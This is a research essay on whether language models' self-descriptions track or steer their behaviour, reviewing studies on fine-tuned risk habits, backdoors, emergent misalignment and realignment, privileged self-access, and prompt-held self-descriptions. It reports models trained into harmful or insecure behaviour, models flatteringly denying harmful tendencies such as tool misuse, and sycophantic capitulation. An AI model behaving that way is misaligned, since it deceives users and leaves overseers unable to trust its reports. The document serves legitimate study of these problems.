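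Monitoring and control can each exist without the other. A student may know which words she will forget and still study every word at the same pace, or she may change her pace at random. Even when both are present, control may not help. Nelson and Leonesio (1988) found that people spent more time on the items they judged difficult but gained little or nothing in later recall, a result the researchers called the "labor-in-vain effect".

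The difficulty of a word could explain both why a student rates it as poorly learned and why she restudies it. There is also evidence that people base some judgments on how much effort an item took, so control also informs monitoring. Metcalfe and Finn (2008), in *Evidence That Judgments of Learning Are Causally Related to Study Choice*, separated the judgment from the learning. They varied how often two sets of word pairs appeared in two rounds of study, so that by the end people recalled both sets about equally well but were less confident about one of them. The participants tended to choose that set for further study, which is good evidence that the judgment itself influenced the choice.

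### The good regulator theorem

A student who controls her studying well would seem to need a model of her own memory. In control theory, the classic argument for a requirement of this kind comes from Roger Conant and Ross Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*. In their setup, a system is in some state S, a regulator produces a response R, and the two together determine an outcome Z. For example, a room may be cold, mild or hot, a thermostat may heat it, cool it or do nothing, and the outcome is the resulting temperature. Regulation is successful to the extent that it keeps the outcome predictable, which Conant and Ashby measured by its entropy:

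H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log p(z)

The entropy is zero when only one outcome ever occurs, and it rises as the probability spreads over more outcomes.

Conant and Ashby begin their proof by supposing that the regulator sometimes gives one response to a state of the system and sometimes another, and that these lead to different outcomes. If it always gave the response that leads to whichever outcome is more common overall, the outcome probabilities would become more unequal and the entropy would fall. With two outcomes, moving from a 60–40 split to 70–30 lowers the entropy from about 0.97 to 0.88 bits. All of an optimal regulator's responses to a given state must therefore lead to the same outcome. Varying them is unnecessary, so the simplest optimal regulator always gives the same response to the same state. Its responses are then a function of the system's states, R = h(S), and this function is what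 Conant and Ashby mean by a model.

The converse of the theorem, that every model of a system is a good regulator of it, is false because a model can have no effect on the system or the wrong one. A thermometer's readings are a function of the room's temperature, but a thermometer that isn't connected to the heating regulates nothing. The responses of a thermostat wired backwards are also a function of the temperature, but it would heat a hot room.

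Critics have also pointed out how little the theorem requires. A function may give the same response to every state, so a device that did nothing would count as a model of the room if leaving the heating off always worked. Low entropy also doesn't guarantee a good result, since a room that is always at 40 degrees Celsius has a perfectly predictable temperature. John Wentworth's *Fixing the Good Regulator Theorem* (2021) proposes a stronger version, in which the regulator must summarize its observations before it learns which goal it must pursue. If the range of possible goals is wide enough, the best summary has to keep all the information the observations contain about the system's state. Such a summary is much closer to a model in the ordinary sense, but the result still shows only what good regulation requires.

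### What each account would require of a language model

In Anscombe's terms, the important case is a model that has called itself cautious and then chooses a coin flip over a safe option. If the description governs its behavior, the model should move back towards the safe option. If the model only changes the description and starts to call itself risk-seeking, then the description was just a record of its behavior.

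Hampshire and Hart would require the model to decide what to do by weighing the options, and even an accurate forecast based on its last hundred choices would not count. Moran would require its answer to "Do you prefer the gamble?" to express a commitment that it also acts on when it chooses. New reasons against gambling should then change both the answer and the choice, without the model first having to observe that its behavior has changed.

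For Velleman's theory to apply to a language model, expecting to gamble would have to make the model more likely to gamble, through a tendency to do what it expects of itself. Language models also tend to continue a text consistently, which could produce the same effect. If a prediction about a fictional gambler influenced that character's next move in a story just as much, the effect would have little to do with the model's view of itself.

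McGeer would look for a model that keeps to its self-description under pressure to abandon it and changes its later choices when someone points out a lapse. The model could do this across separate conversations only with further training or stored notes.

In Nelson and Narens's terms, to regulate itself the model would need an internal signal that varies with how well it is doing and a way for that signal to change its processing, as in experiments where confidence affects whether a model abstains. By Conant and Ashby's theorem, if keeping the model's risk-taking steady requires different corrections for different internal states, the corrections must depend on those states. The model could meet this condition without describing itself in words.

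## How accurately models describe what they do

Most experiments on self-reports compare what a model writes about itself with what it does. They do not change the report to see whether the behavior follows, so they measure only how well the report tracks the behavior. Agreement ranges from nearly perfect in models newly trained into a strong habit to almost none when researchers ask an ordinary model how often it gives in to pressure.

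### Habits that researchers train into a model

Betley and colleagues, who began this line of work in January 2025, studied more than risky lotteries. According to Bozoukov and colleagues, Betley's team also trained models to write insecure code or to play a game called Make Me Say. In this game, the model has to get its conversation partner to say a certain word, such as "ring", without using the word or giving away the aim.

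Bozoukov and colleagues repeated all three experiments to find out how little training was enough. Their rank-1 adapter did as well on risk as a rank-32 adapter spread over the whole network. On insecure code, 85% of answers counted as self-aware with the small adapter and 82% with the large one. The small adapter scored lower only in Make Me Say, with 66% and 56% for two target words, compared with 72% and 68% for the large one. The comparison somewhat favors the small adapter, because the researchers reported its score from whichever layer worked best.

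The single vector that replaced the adapter was either extracted as the main direction of the changes the adapter had made to the activations or trained directly to make the desired answers more probable. The trained vector did at least as well as the adapter in every case. The extracted vector's largest drop was on insecure code, where it scored 76%, compared with 85% for the adapter.

These scores cover only the self-descriptions, but an early replication of the risk experiment on Gemma 3 12B also measured the model's choices. It used 288 questions, such as whether to post a meme that would certainly get 100 likes or one that would get either 1,000 likes or none. After training on most of them, the model picked the kind of option it had learned to prefer in about 97% of the remaining questions, and its answers about its own attitude to risk shifted to match. A single trained vector did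 slightly better on the choices than an adapter in the same layer.

If one vector changes both the model's behavior and its report of that behavior, training did not have to teach the two separately. This helps explain how a model can describe a habit that nobody trained it to describe.

But the vector may cause both the answer and the choice without containing information about the model in particular. In the Gemma 3 replication, the researchers reworded some questions to remove the word "you", and the vector's effects hardly changed. This would be expected if the vector represents risk or caution in general.

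Bozoukov and colleagues similarly found that the vectors for two habits, risk and insecure code, pointed in nearly unrelated directions. Their cosine similarities were between −0.27 and 0.19, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. When the researchers applied the risk vectors to questions about code, or the code vectors to questions about risk, only 10% to 22% of the answers counted as self-aware. A vector that gave the model better access to facts about itself should have helped with both. However, the model may have already had a general ability to describe itself before the fine-tuning, which works with whatever concept is active. The vectors would not include this ability, because they capture only what the training added.

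A conditional habit is a harder test, because a general push toward risk is not enough for a model to describe it accurately. Betley and colleagues found that models could, to some extent, report having a backdoor, a habit that appears only when the prompt contains a certain trigger. The researchers who worked on Gemma 3 12B could not reproduce this. They trained models to take risks only after a trigger, but the original model, which had no backdoor, reported one just as often as the trained models did. They suggested that the model may have been too small, or that Betley and colleagues' result was partly luck.

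### Models made harmful and then retrained

Researchers can also change a behavior and then try to change it back. Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) did this with the full, mini and nano versions of GPT-4.1 in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*. They fine-tuned some models on 800 trivia questions with wrong answers and others on 6,000 coding tasks with insecure solutions. Such narrow training can make a model harmful in unrelated areas, an effect called emergent misalignment. One trivia model, for example, recommended using threats in personal relationships. The researchers then retrained each model on the same kind of questions or tasks, this time with correct answers or secure code.

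To measure harm, they gave the models 320 prompts designed to provoke abusive or dangerous answers. Each model answered every prompt ten times, another copy of GPT-4.1 rated the answers, and only the most harmful of the ten counted. To measure self-assessment, they asked each model in four ways whether it was harmless or harmful. The model had to choose one of the two words, rate statements about itself, give a number, or answer an unrelated question in one of two languages, one standing for harmless and the other for harmful. The language question is a useful check because a model cannot answer it with a stock phrase about being a harmless assistant.

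Across all 15 models (three originals, six harmful ones and six retrained ones), self-assessed and measured harm had a rank correlation of 0.79. However, on average, the retrained trivia models rated their own harmfulness at 0.14 on a scale from 0 to 1, while their measured harm was still 0.43. The table shows where the gap came from.

| Trivia model | Measured harm: original | After wrong answers | After correct answers | Self-assessed harm: original | After wrong answers | After correct answers |
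|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 0.07 | 0.80 | 0.18 | 0.00 | 0.64 | 0.00 |
| Mini | 0.08 | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.00 | 0.59 | 0.26 |
| Nano | 0.07 | 0.73 | 0.60 | 0.06 | 0.63 | 0.17 |

The two scores are not directly comparable, because the harm score reflects the worst of ten answers. How far each score returned toward its original value is more informative. In the nano model, self-assessed harm went about 80% of the way back, but measured harm went only about 20%. Counting only the worst answer could hide some of the improvement, but probably not enough to explain the whole gap. If every answer were either completely harmful or completely harmless, and the chance of a harmful one were the same for every prompt, the nano model's harm scores would mean that its share of harmful answers rose from under 1% to about 12%, then fell only to about 9%.

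Among the six retrained models, self-assessments correlated only weakly with measured harm, with a rank correlation of about 0.4 calculated from the published averages. The nano trivia model was the most harmful of the six, but it rated itself less harmful than the mini and nano code models, whose measured harm was about half as high or lower. Much of the overall correlation therefore seems to come from the large differences between the original, harmful and retrained groups.

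Vaugrante and colleagues recommend asking models about their own safety as a supplement to behavioral tests, but warn that the answers are not sufficient for oversight. For example, a developer who relied on the nano model's self-assessment after the second round of training would have wrongly concluded that the problem was mostly solved.

These results show that self-reports can follow a change in disposition, in both directions, without examples of the behavior in the prompt. They provide little evidence about self-regulation, because the researchers changed the training, which could affect the report and the behavior separately. If anything, the nano model is evidence against a strong influence of one on the other, since its self-description improved greatly while its behavior hardly did. But this evidence is weak, because the second round of training might have changed what the model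 writes about itself without changing any self-representation behind it. Vaugrante and colleagues acknowledge that describing oneself as harmful may simply be another behavior the models learned.

### Whether a model has privileged access to itself

A model's self-reports might be accurate only because they draw on information anyone could use, such as the training data or general knowledge about AI assistants. Some researchers have therefore asked whether a model has *privileged access*, a way of finding out about itself that others lack.

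The best-known test is in *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024). The researchers asked models to predict a property of their response to a short hypothetical task, such as the second character of their continuation of "Near the summits of Mount". The models could not reason in writing before predicting. The researchers then gave the same model the task in a separate conversation and checked the prediction against its response.

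Without special training, models predicted their own behavior about as accurately as if they had always guessed the most common answer. The researchers fine-tuned each model on 30,000 correct predictions about its own behavior, then tested it on new kinds of tasks. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 32.6% to 49.4%. To test whether this accuracy depended on a model's access to itself, they also trained a second model on the same kind of data about the first. Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own behavior correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, a stronger model overall, predicted Llama's behavior correctly only 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o also predicted its own behavior better than Llama did, at 49.4% compared with 36.6%. More data did not close the gap in predicting Llama, because GPT-4o's accuracy leveled off at about 35%.

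In another experiment, Binder and colleagues took the GPT-4o model that they had trained to predict itself and fine-tuned it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This changed the model's behavior, but the new training contained no predictions. On tasks where its behavior had changed, the model's predictions matched its new behavior 35.4% of the time and its old behavior 21.7% of the time. If the model had only memorized facts about itself during the earlier training, its predictions should have kept matching its old behavior.

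The researchers suggest that the model simulates itself by first computing the answer it would give, such as "Fuji", and then picking out the second character. This would explain why the models failed when the answer was long. They could not predict the sentiment of a movie review they would write or the name of a story's main character, perhaps because a network cannot work out a whole story before writing the first word.

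If a model predicted its behavior by simulating itself, the prediction would be accurate because it depends on the process that produces the behavior. In self-regulation, the behavior depends on the prediction instead. The model also made its predictions in separate conversations, so they could not have affected the answers it was predicting. More generally, privileged access concerns the source of information rather than its effects, just as a person's ability to sense her own heartbeat in a way that nobody else can does not keep her heart beating.

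### Later doubts about privileged access

Even in the original experiments, Llama had no advantage in predicting one behavior that matters in practice: whether it would change its answer in response to a hint or a question such as "Are you sure?" After Binder and colleagues trained models to make this prediction, Llama predicted its own responses with 74.5% accuracy, while GPT-4o predicted Llama's responses with 76.5% accuracy.

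*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (Song, Lederman and colleagues, 2025) argues that researchers have been too ready to credit models with introspection. It responds to a proposal by Iulia Comșa and Murray Shanahan that a model introspects if it describes an internal state accurately and that state helped cause the description. Song and colleagues object that a patient who reads her temperature from a thermometer would meet this condition, although anyone else in the room could read it too. They propose that a model introspects only if its way of learning about its internal states is more reliable than any method an outsider could use with the same amount of computation or less.

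One test used temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's choice of words is. Four models from OpenAI and Google each wrote a sentence and then judged whether their temperature was high or low. They nearly always answered "high" when told to write a crazy sentence and "low" when told to write a factual one, regardless of the actual setting. Their judgments were no more accurate than chance, and no more accurate than those of other models that had read the same sentence.

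This is good evidence that a plausible self-report can be based entirely on the visible text. It is weaker evidence about dispositions, because temperature normally takes effect after the network has computed its probabilities. The network may therefore have no internal trace of the temperature, whereas a disposition learned in training is stored in its weights. Song and colleagues themselves cite the experiments by Binder and colleagues as evidence that larger models can have privileged access after fine-tuning.

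A more serious doubt is whether predicting single answers has much to do with knowing one's own tendencies. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) trained four models as Binder and colleagues had. The training improved single-answer predictions, and Llama 3.3 70B, for example, went from 45.8% to 73.6% on new ones. They also asked the models how often they would behave in certain ways across whole classes of situations, and compared the estimates with measured rates. Llama's estimates hardly improved, with an average correlation of 0.18 before the training and 0.19 after. The other three models' estimates also improved little.

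Blandfort and Pawar hypothesize that a network already computes information about its next answer when it processes a prompt, so fine-tuning only has to teach it to report that information. They suggest that the network never computes the overall rate of a behavior across many situations while it processes any one of them. If this is right, a model could be very good at predicting its next answer and still be unable to estimate how often it gives in to pressure.

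### What ordinary models know about their habits

In their main study, Blandfort and Pawar compared nine models from six developers, none specially trained to predict their own behavior. They ran the three most advanced models both with and without written reasoning. The nine evaluations included tests for demographic bias, lying under pressure and exploiting flaws in how a task is scored.

Each evaluation had several conditions. In the test of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, each condition was an academic subject. The researchers measured how often a model abandoned a correct answer in that subject after the user disagreed. They then asked the model to estimate this rate, and calculated the correlation between its estimates and the measured rates. A model that gave in more often on law than on chemistry could therefore score well by giving a higher estimate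 for law, even if all its estimates were too low. A model that gave the same estimate for every subject scored zero.

The researchers varied the information the model received and whether it estimated its own behavior or that of "capable AI agents in general". They also checked how well a model's behavior matched the other models' estimates of their own behavior.

| Information in the prompt | Model's answers about itself | Its answers about AI agents in general | Other models' average answers about themselves |
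|---|---|---|---|
| Description of the situation | +0.04 | +0.16 | +0.10 |
| Exact test questions | +0.24 | +0.28 | +0.35 |

Given only a description, models could barely predict when they would behave in a given way. Llama 3.3 70B, for example, predicted that it would abandon a correct answer in 0% of cases, whatever the subject. Seeing the exact questions helped, but asking a model about itself brought no detectable benefit over asking it about AI agents in general. The difference between 0.24 and 0.28 is well within the margin of error.

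The averaged answers of other models did better still, no doubt partly because averaging cancels out some individual errors. A separate comparison is more telling because it doesn't average answers. Blandfort and Pawar checked each model's answers about itself against the behavior of every model in turn, and found that the answers fitted other models almost as well as the model that gave them. The average correlation was 0.27 with the model's own behavior and 0.25 with the behavior of others.

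This would be unsurprising if all the models behaved alike, since there would be nothing distinctive for any of them to know. To check, the researchers estimated how much of the reliable variation in a model's behavior was specific to that model:

specific share = 1 − (r/c)²

Here r is the correlation between the model's measured rates and the average rates of the other models, and c is the highest correlation a perfect predictor could reach given measurement noise. If r is 0.6 and c is 0.9, the specific share is about 0.56. The share was only about 0.04 in tests of which academic subjects are hard for a model, but about 0.97 in tests of whether AI agents follow a company's policies. Some tests therefore had plenty of model-specific behavior to predict. In the agent tests, however, a model received only the start of a long interaction, so its poor predictions may partly reflect how hard such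 interactions are to forecast.

The researchers also gave models a record of their own measured behavior in other conditions. This raised the correlation to 0.19, but Claude Sonnet 4, acting as an outside analyst, reached 0.28 with the same records. The models used the information in their own records less effectively than the outside analyst did.

Models' self-descriptions show some signs of a small model-specific component. After the researchers removed everything that the other models' behavior could predict, a model's answers about the exact questions still correlated at 0.12 with its own behavior (95% confidence interval 0.05 to 0.20). This might be self-knowledge, but Blandfort and Pawar point out that it could also come from reading the questions well, which would work for models outside the comparison too. More advanced models did not describe themselves detectably better, though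 the study was too small to rule out a modest improvement.

### A flattering bias

Models gave more favorable estimates for themselves than for AI agents in general. In the six evaluations where a high rate means harmful behavior, their estimates for themselves were lower by an average of 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1 when they had only a description, and by 0.09 when they saw the exact questions. In the test of academic ability, where a high rate is good, their estimates for themselves were higher, so a simple habit of giving low numbers would not explain the pattern. The researchers had predicted in advance that models would understate their harmful behavior, but they added this analysis after seeing the results, so it needs confirmation.

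The bias was strongest in a test of whether models would misuse tools under pressure. The models' answers about themselves were uniformly denials, but their estimates for AI agents in general varied and were partly accurate. The models evidently had some relevant information that their answers about themselves did not reflect. It is hard to tell from the answers alone whether safety training suppressed this information or the models repeated a familiar kind of denial.

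A model's statement that it would not do something should give a developer little reassurance. The bias does not show whether a model's view of itself affects its behavior. Even an inaccurate self-description can guide what a model does, and Blandfort and Pawar only compared models' reports with their behavior.

Two other studies, each covering 25 models, also found a weak connection between self-reports and behavior. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) used a questionnaire about habits typical of language models, such as refusing harmless requests. Their answers had an average correlation of only 0.09 with human ratings of their behavior, though verbosity was a partial exception at 0.40. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) found that all the models rated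 themselves low on impulsiveness. Yet when advising users on dilemmas that divided human judges, most of them recommended the impulsive option more than half the time.

### Why the fine-tuned models do better

The kind of knowledge each test requires may help explain why these results seem to conflict with the finding that models call themselves risk-seeking after a few hundred training examples. A fine-tuned model only has to report its general tendency, after training has changed that tendency a lot. Blandfort and Pawar's models had to identify the situations in which they would behave worse, and they often differed only subtly from other models.

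The fine-tuned models also can't be relying only on general knowledge about AI assistants, which would lead them to describe themselves as careful and harmless, as the original GPT-4.1 models did. When a model starts to describe itself as harmful after training on wrong trivia answers, its report reflects something about that particular model. The fine-tuning experiments are therefore better evidence that self-descriptions track the individual model, even though the trained habits are unusually strong and artificial.

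Blandfort and Pawar's hypothesis about single answers suggests another reason. In the risk experiments, the adapter added nearly the same vector to the activations whatever the text was about, so the cause of the habit was present even when the model processed a question about itself. An ordinary tendency, such as giving in more often on some subjects than on others, may have no single internal cause like this. If so, accurate reports about installed habits are a poor guide to how well models can describe habits they pick up in ordinary training.

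### Teaching a model its own record

If ordinary models lack knowledge of their own tendencies, developers could try to train it into them. Blandfort and Pawar tried this with four models, using yes-or-no questions about a wide range of behaviors. They measured how much more often a model endorsed a behavior when the endorsing answer was "yes" than when it was "no". This gap varies a lot between models, so general knowledge about AI assistants helps little in predicting it. During training, each model saw sample questions of one kind and learned to state how many times out of 100 it would answer "yes", with the correct number taken from its own measured answers.

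All four models became better at predicting their own gaps in categories that the training had left out. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the correlation rose from −0.17 to 0.72. The benefits were narrow, however. Predictions about demographic bias improved somewhat, but predictions about sycophancy and academic ability showed no consistent gain.

The training also changed the behavior that the models were learning to describe. The gap shifted by an average of 0.27 in Llama 3.3 70B and by 0.04 to 0.12 in the other three models. A model can therefore learn to describe accurately how it behaved before the training and stop behaving that way as a result. The researchers call this a fixed-point problem. They could measure the new behavior and train on that, but the next round might change it again. The description would stay accurate only once further training no longer changed the behavior.

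Training on statements about the model changed its behavior, but this was probably a side effect of fine-tuning rather than the self-description governing what the model did. The record described how the model already behaved, so if the description had governed the behavior, we would expect the behavior to stay close to the record. In Llama it moved well away. In the test of demographic bias, three of the four models became more like other models after the training, and nothing in their own records accounts for that change. A better test of whether a self-description governs behavior would be to train a model on a false record and see whether its behavior moved toward that record.

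## Experiments that put a model's self-description in its prompt

Putting a self-description in a model's prompt can change what the model does without retraining. Researchers have tried this with the model's own questionnaire answers, with personalities they assigned to it, and with longer descriptions written by it or another model. Models follow some of these descriptions closely and others hardly at all. When a model does follow one, it may be treating the text as an instruction rather than as information about itself.

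### One conversation or two

Kocielnik and colleagues gave 11 models questionnaires and four tasks adapted from psychology. In the risk task, a card game, the model is told that some of the 32 cards carry penalties and decides how many to turn over. In the sycophancy task, it answers a moral dilemma, reads a conflicting opinion and answers again. In the honesty task, it answers factual questions and rates its confidence, then rates it again on review. In the implicit bias task, it pairs terms for social groups with other words, and the researchers score how far the pairings follow stereotypes.

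One questionnaire had items about specific policies for each task, such as "When making risky decisions in this card game, I intend to flip cards carefully". Each task had two policies, which for sycophancy were relying on independent judgment and deferring when uncertain. The other was the Big Five, a standard inventory of broad traits such as agreeableness and neuroticism. The researchers did not tell the models that a task would follow or that they should act on their answers. They ran each model with 27 combinations of temperature, random seed and system prompt, which gave about 54 observations per model and task across the two policies.

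Within one conversation, the specific questionnaire's correlation with behavior averaged +0.40 across risk-taking, sycophancy and honesty. This is similar to the correlation between people's intentions and their actions, which the researchers put at 0.25 to 0.50. On the same tasks, the best Big Five traits reached only +0.06 or +0.07.

The researchers then moved the task to a separate conversation, with the same settings but no record of the questionnaire. The table's last two columns show how well a model's answers and its behavior each correlated between the two arrangements.

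| Task | Link in same conversation | Link across conversations | Stability of answers | Stability of behavior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-taking | +0.22 | +0.12 | +0.23 | +0.41 |
| Sycophancy | +0.47 | −0.07 | +0.59 | −0.02 |
| Honesty | +0.67 | +0.53 | +0.81 | +0.45 |
| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 | +0.52 | +0.98 |

The link disappeared for sycophancy because the models' behavior changed while their self-descriptions stayed much the same. Qwen3-235B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1 almost never gave in to the conflicting opinion when a questionnaire about independent judgment was in the conversation, but gave in 75% to 100% of the time without it. A safety auditor who ran the questionnaire and the sycophancy test in one conversation would wrongly conclude that these models resist pressure. Kocielnik and colleagues therefore recommend separate conversations for any test meant to predict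 how a model will behave in use.

### Priming and common causes

They attribute the sycophancy result to priming. Models tend to adopt a policy that a prompt asks them to evaluate, so a questionnaire about relying on independent judgment acts as a weak instruction to do so while it stays in the context window. A model may also endorse whatever policy a questionnaire presents. Both tendencies make the model's answers agree with its behavior, even if it had no settled disposition beforehand.

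The context window contained both the questions and the model's answers, so the experiment does not separate their effects. The questions may have mattered more, judging by one statistical check. For each setting, the researchers calculated how much more strongly a model endorsed independence than deference, and compared this with the difference in how often it gave in after the two questionnaires. The correlation was −0.02, so a model that endorsed independence more strongly was no better at resisting pressure. The equivalent correlation for risk-taking was +0.46, so the answers may have mattered there, although the settings could have shifted both the answers and the choices.

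For honesty and implicit bias, Kocielnik and colleagues favor a common cause in the models' training, because the link persisted in separate conversations. The evidence is weaker than the table suggests, because the honesty result depends mainly on three models. Claude Haiku 4.5, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3-235B had correlations between 0.86 and 0.97, while seven of the other eight models had correlations of 0.15 or less.

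Correlations as high as 0.97 probably come from the difference between the two honesty policies rather than from small changes in temperature or seed. If a model favors one policy and also scores higher on it, its 54 observations form two clusters, which produces a high correlation. The self-report would then track behavior only in that the model correctly indicated which policy it follows more closely. The researchers scored the two policies on different measures, so one may also have been easier to follow. They call the honesty result provisional.

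The link for implicit bias is negative, meaning models followed a policy less closely when they endorsed it more. Kocielnik and colleagues compare this to people who try to suppress a bias and end up showing more of it. A simpler explanation is that the models' bias hardly changed. A model that shows the same bias in every conversation will score badly on following an "unbiased" policy and well on following a "fast and intuitive" one. If it endorses only the unbiased policy, its answers and behavior will correlate negatively. The near-perfect stability of behavior on this task fits that explanation, as does the weak positive correlation of +0.16 that the researchers found when they compared differences in the raw bias scores.

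### Assigned personalities

Researchers can also write the self-description themselves. In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) assigned 12 models either an agreeable persona or one high in self-regulation, which here means self-control as psychologists measure it in people. The researchers built each persona from words typical of the trait and tried three ways of writing the prompt. They then gave the models personality questionnaires, and tested the agreeable persona for sycophancy and the self-controlled one on the card game.

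Logistic regression was used to test how well each measure predicted whether a model had a persona. A coefficient β means that a score one standard deviation higher multiplies the odds of a persona by e^β. For self-reported agreeableness, β was between 3.6 and 4.4 depending on the prompt, so the odds rose by a factor of about 37 to 81. For sycophancy, β was between −0.05 and 0.32, a factor of 0.95 to 1.4. Self-reported self-control also predicted the self-control persona, with β between 2.2 and 2.9, but risk-taking did not reliably predict it under any of the three prompts.

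These numbers indicate how easily the persona can be identified from a measure, not how much the behavior changed. The self-report analysis also used six traits at once, while the behavior analysis used one measure. The plain-language summary of *The Personality Illusion*, published by the machine-learning conference ICML, is suitably moderate in concluding that personas had a "much weaker effect" on behavior than on self-descriptions.

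Kocielnik and colleagues later tried 30 more detailed characters with their specific questionnaires. In separate conversations, the characters usually made a model's self-reports more consistent, but they didn't restore the link between self-report and behavior in any model that had lost it. For honesty, the link weakened from +0.53 to +0.38.

The weak effect of broad personas may reflect how little they specify, rather than a general inability of models to act on a description. These results seem to conflict with the foraging experiment in *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?*, where personas changed risk-taking in almost exactly the intended order. However, those personas stated an attitude to risk and an intention for risky choices, so it was fairly clear how to act on them. It is less clear what an agreeable character should do about a moral dilemma, since a person can be agreeable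 without abandoning a considered view.

### The Quine Test

If a model's self-description captures its preferences, another model that follows the description should make the same choices. *The Quine Test* (Babu, Yamshchikov and Shpilman, 2026) tried this with ten models. A quine is a computer program that prints its own source code, and the test was whether a model could similarly write a text that reproduces its behavior.

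The researchers measured preferences with 110 questions, each a choice between two short options. In one, the model chose between "A memorable rounded figure for the headline" and "The exact awkward figure with its decimals intact". Others concerned ethics, culture, AI governance and the model itself. The researchers had started with 200 questions and dropped those where the model's answer depended too much on which option came first. They normally asked each question four times, twice in each order, and recorded how often the model chose each option.

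Each author model then described itself, and the researchers put the description in the system prompt of a receiver model. They scored how closely the receiver's choices matched the author's with a measure they call fidelity:

F = 1 − average of JSD(p, q) over all questions

JSD(p, q) = H((p + q)/2) − (H(p) + H(q))/2

Here p and q are the probabilities that the author and the receiver choose a given option, and H is the entropy of such a choice in bits. Fidelity is 1 if the two models choose each option with the same probability on every question, and 0 if they always make opposite choices. If the author always picks an option that the receiver picks half the time, that question contributes about 0.69. Fidelity is therefore not the percentage of answers that match. Unrelated models averaged about 0.89 before reading anything.

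In Babu and colleagues' worked example, DeepSeek-V3 was the author and GLM-4.5-Air the receiver. GLM's fidelity to DeepSeek was 0.886 with an ordinary prompt and fell to 0.831 after GLM read DeepSeek's 500-word description of itself, so the description made GLM less like DeepSeek. A fresh copy of DeepSeek also scored lower with the description, at 0.929 compared with 0.985 for the ordinary prompt. Because the fresh copy already scored higher than GLM without the description, its higher score with it doesn't show that it made better use of the text.

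The result was similar across 20 pairs of author and receiver. The 500-word descriptions lowered average fidelity from 0.892 to 0.875. Ten receivers became significantly less like the author and only one became more like it. Descriptions of 100 or 2,000 words did no better on average. Neither did telling the author that another system would use the text, or telling the receiver to answer as the entity described. Babu and colleagues estimated that the largest average gain consistent with their data was below 0.01 in every version of the test with a self-description in the system prompt. This estimate allows for chance in the choice of questions but not in the choice of models or descriptions.

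The receivers could follow a text when it was specific enough. When the prompt listed the author's answers to all 110 questions, fidelity rose to between 0.955 and 0.960. But listing the author's answers to about half the questions produced no average gain in fidelity on the rest.

### Descriptions written under a policy

Describing preferences in general terms can work too. Babu and colleagues wrote three policies of about 150 words each, none of which mentioned the test questions. One favored caution and human oversight, another favored autonomy and discovery, and the third favored the greatest total welfare. They put each policy in the prompt of each of three models and asked the model to describe itself. They then gave either the policy or the resulting self-description to the other models.

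The policy text raised fidelity to the author's new choices by 0.198, and the self-description raised it by 0.185. On the same questions, the self-descriptions these models wrote without a policy changed fidelity by −0.010. The receivers could turn a general description into choices, so the self-descriptions written without a policy must have failed for another reason.

The ordinary descriptions may have been inaccurate. Blandfort and Pawar found that models have little information about their own habits without special training, so their descriptions might omit whatever distinguishes them from other models. An author working under a policy could restate the policy from its prompt. The comparison also favored the policies because they left more room for improvement. The receivers started with a fidelity of about 0.68 to an author under a policy, compared with about 0.86 to the same author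 under an ordinary prompt. Babu and colleagues do not claim to know which difference mattered. They also did not fine-tune models on the descriptions, which could have a different effect from putting them in the prompt.

### When a model reads its own description

The researchers also gave each model its own ordinary self-description. A model following an accurate description should have stayed close to its usual choices. Instead, average fidelity to those choices fell from 0.979 when the test was simply repeated to 0.918 with the description.

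Unrelated prose accounts for roughly 40% to 60% of this drop. Fidelity fell to 0.954 when the prompt contained a text of about the same length on ocean currents, and to 0.943 when it contained a text about everyday scenes. The rest of the drop could come from models following an inaccurate description of themselves, but it could also come from the first-person style or the instructions that such descriptions often contain.

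Another model's self-description lowered average fidelity to 0.926, nearly the same as the 0.918 with a model's own. The difference comes entirely from Grok 4.3, which fell to 0.843 with its own description and 0.919 with those of others. Without Grok, both averages are 0.927. Most models were therefore no more sensitive to their own description than to another model's.

Receivers also reacted similarly to descriptions from different authors. The changes that two such descriptions produced in the same receiver had an average correlation of 0.53, compared with 0.29 for a description and unrelated prose. Part of the effect seems to be a general response to text about an AI's identity, whichever AI it describes.

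### Self-regulation or instruction-following

When a self-description in a model's prompt changes its behavior, the cause may be self-regulation or ordinary instruction following. Suppose a model describes itself as relying on independent judgment and then, with that description in its context window, keeps its position under pressure. Even if the description made the difference, the model might have done the same if a user had written "rely on your own judgment", because developers train language models to follow instructions.

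A model that acts on text in its prompt could still be regulating itself, since people regulate themselves in much the same way. A woman who leaves herself a note to skip dessert has to read it and follow it, and she might follow the same note from a friend. Her note is a means of self-regulation because it carries her own decision to the moment when she needs it. If she would obey any note on the table, whoever writes the notes controls what she eats. Similarly, a model's written report is a means of self-regulation only if it conveys something about the model and the model gives it more weight than it would give to just any text.

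One way to test the second condition is to keep the description the same and change only its stated author. One version of the prompt would present the description as something the model wrote earlier, and the other as something a different AI wrote about the model. The description must be about the model in both versions, because a model could correctly ignore a description of another AI as irrelevant to itself.

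Suppose a model takes 90% of gambles when its prompt contains no description of it. When the prompt includes a text that calls the model cautious, it takes 60% if the text is attributed to another author and 40% if it is attributed to the model itself. Instruction-following could explain the fall from 90% to 60%, but not the further 20 points that depend on authorship. If the model took 40% of gambles whoever the named author was, there would be no reason to think it gave its own report special weight. Even the extra 20 points might reflect a pattern learned from human writing, in which speakers tend to act as they have said they would. In that case, the self-report would still affect the choice, but the model would not need an internal representation of its own tendencies.

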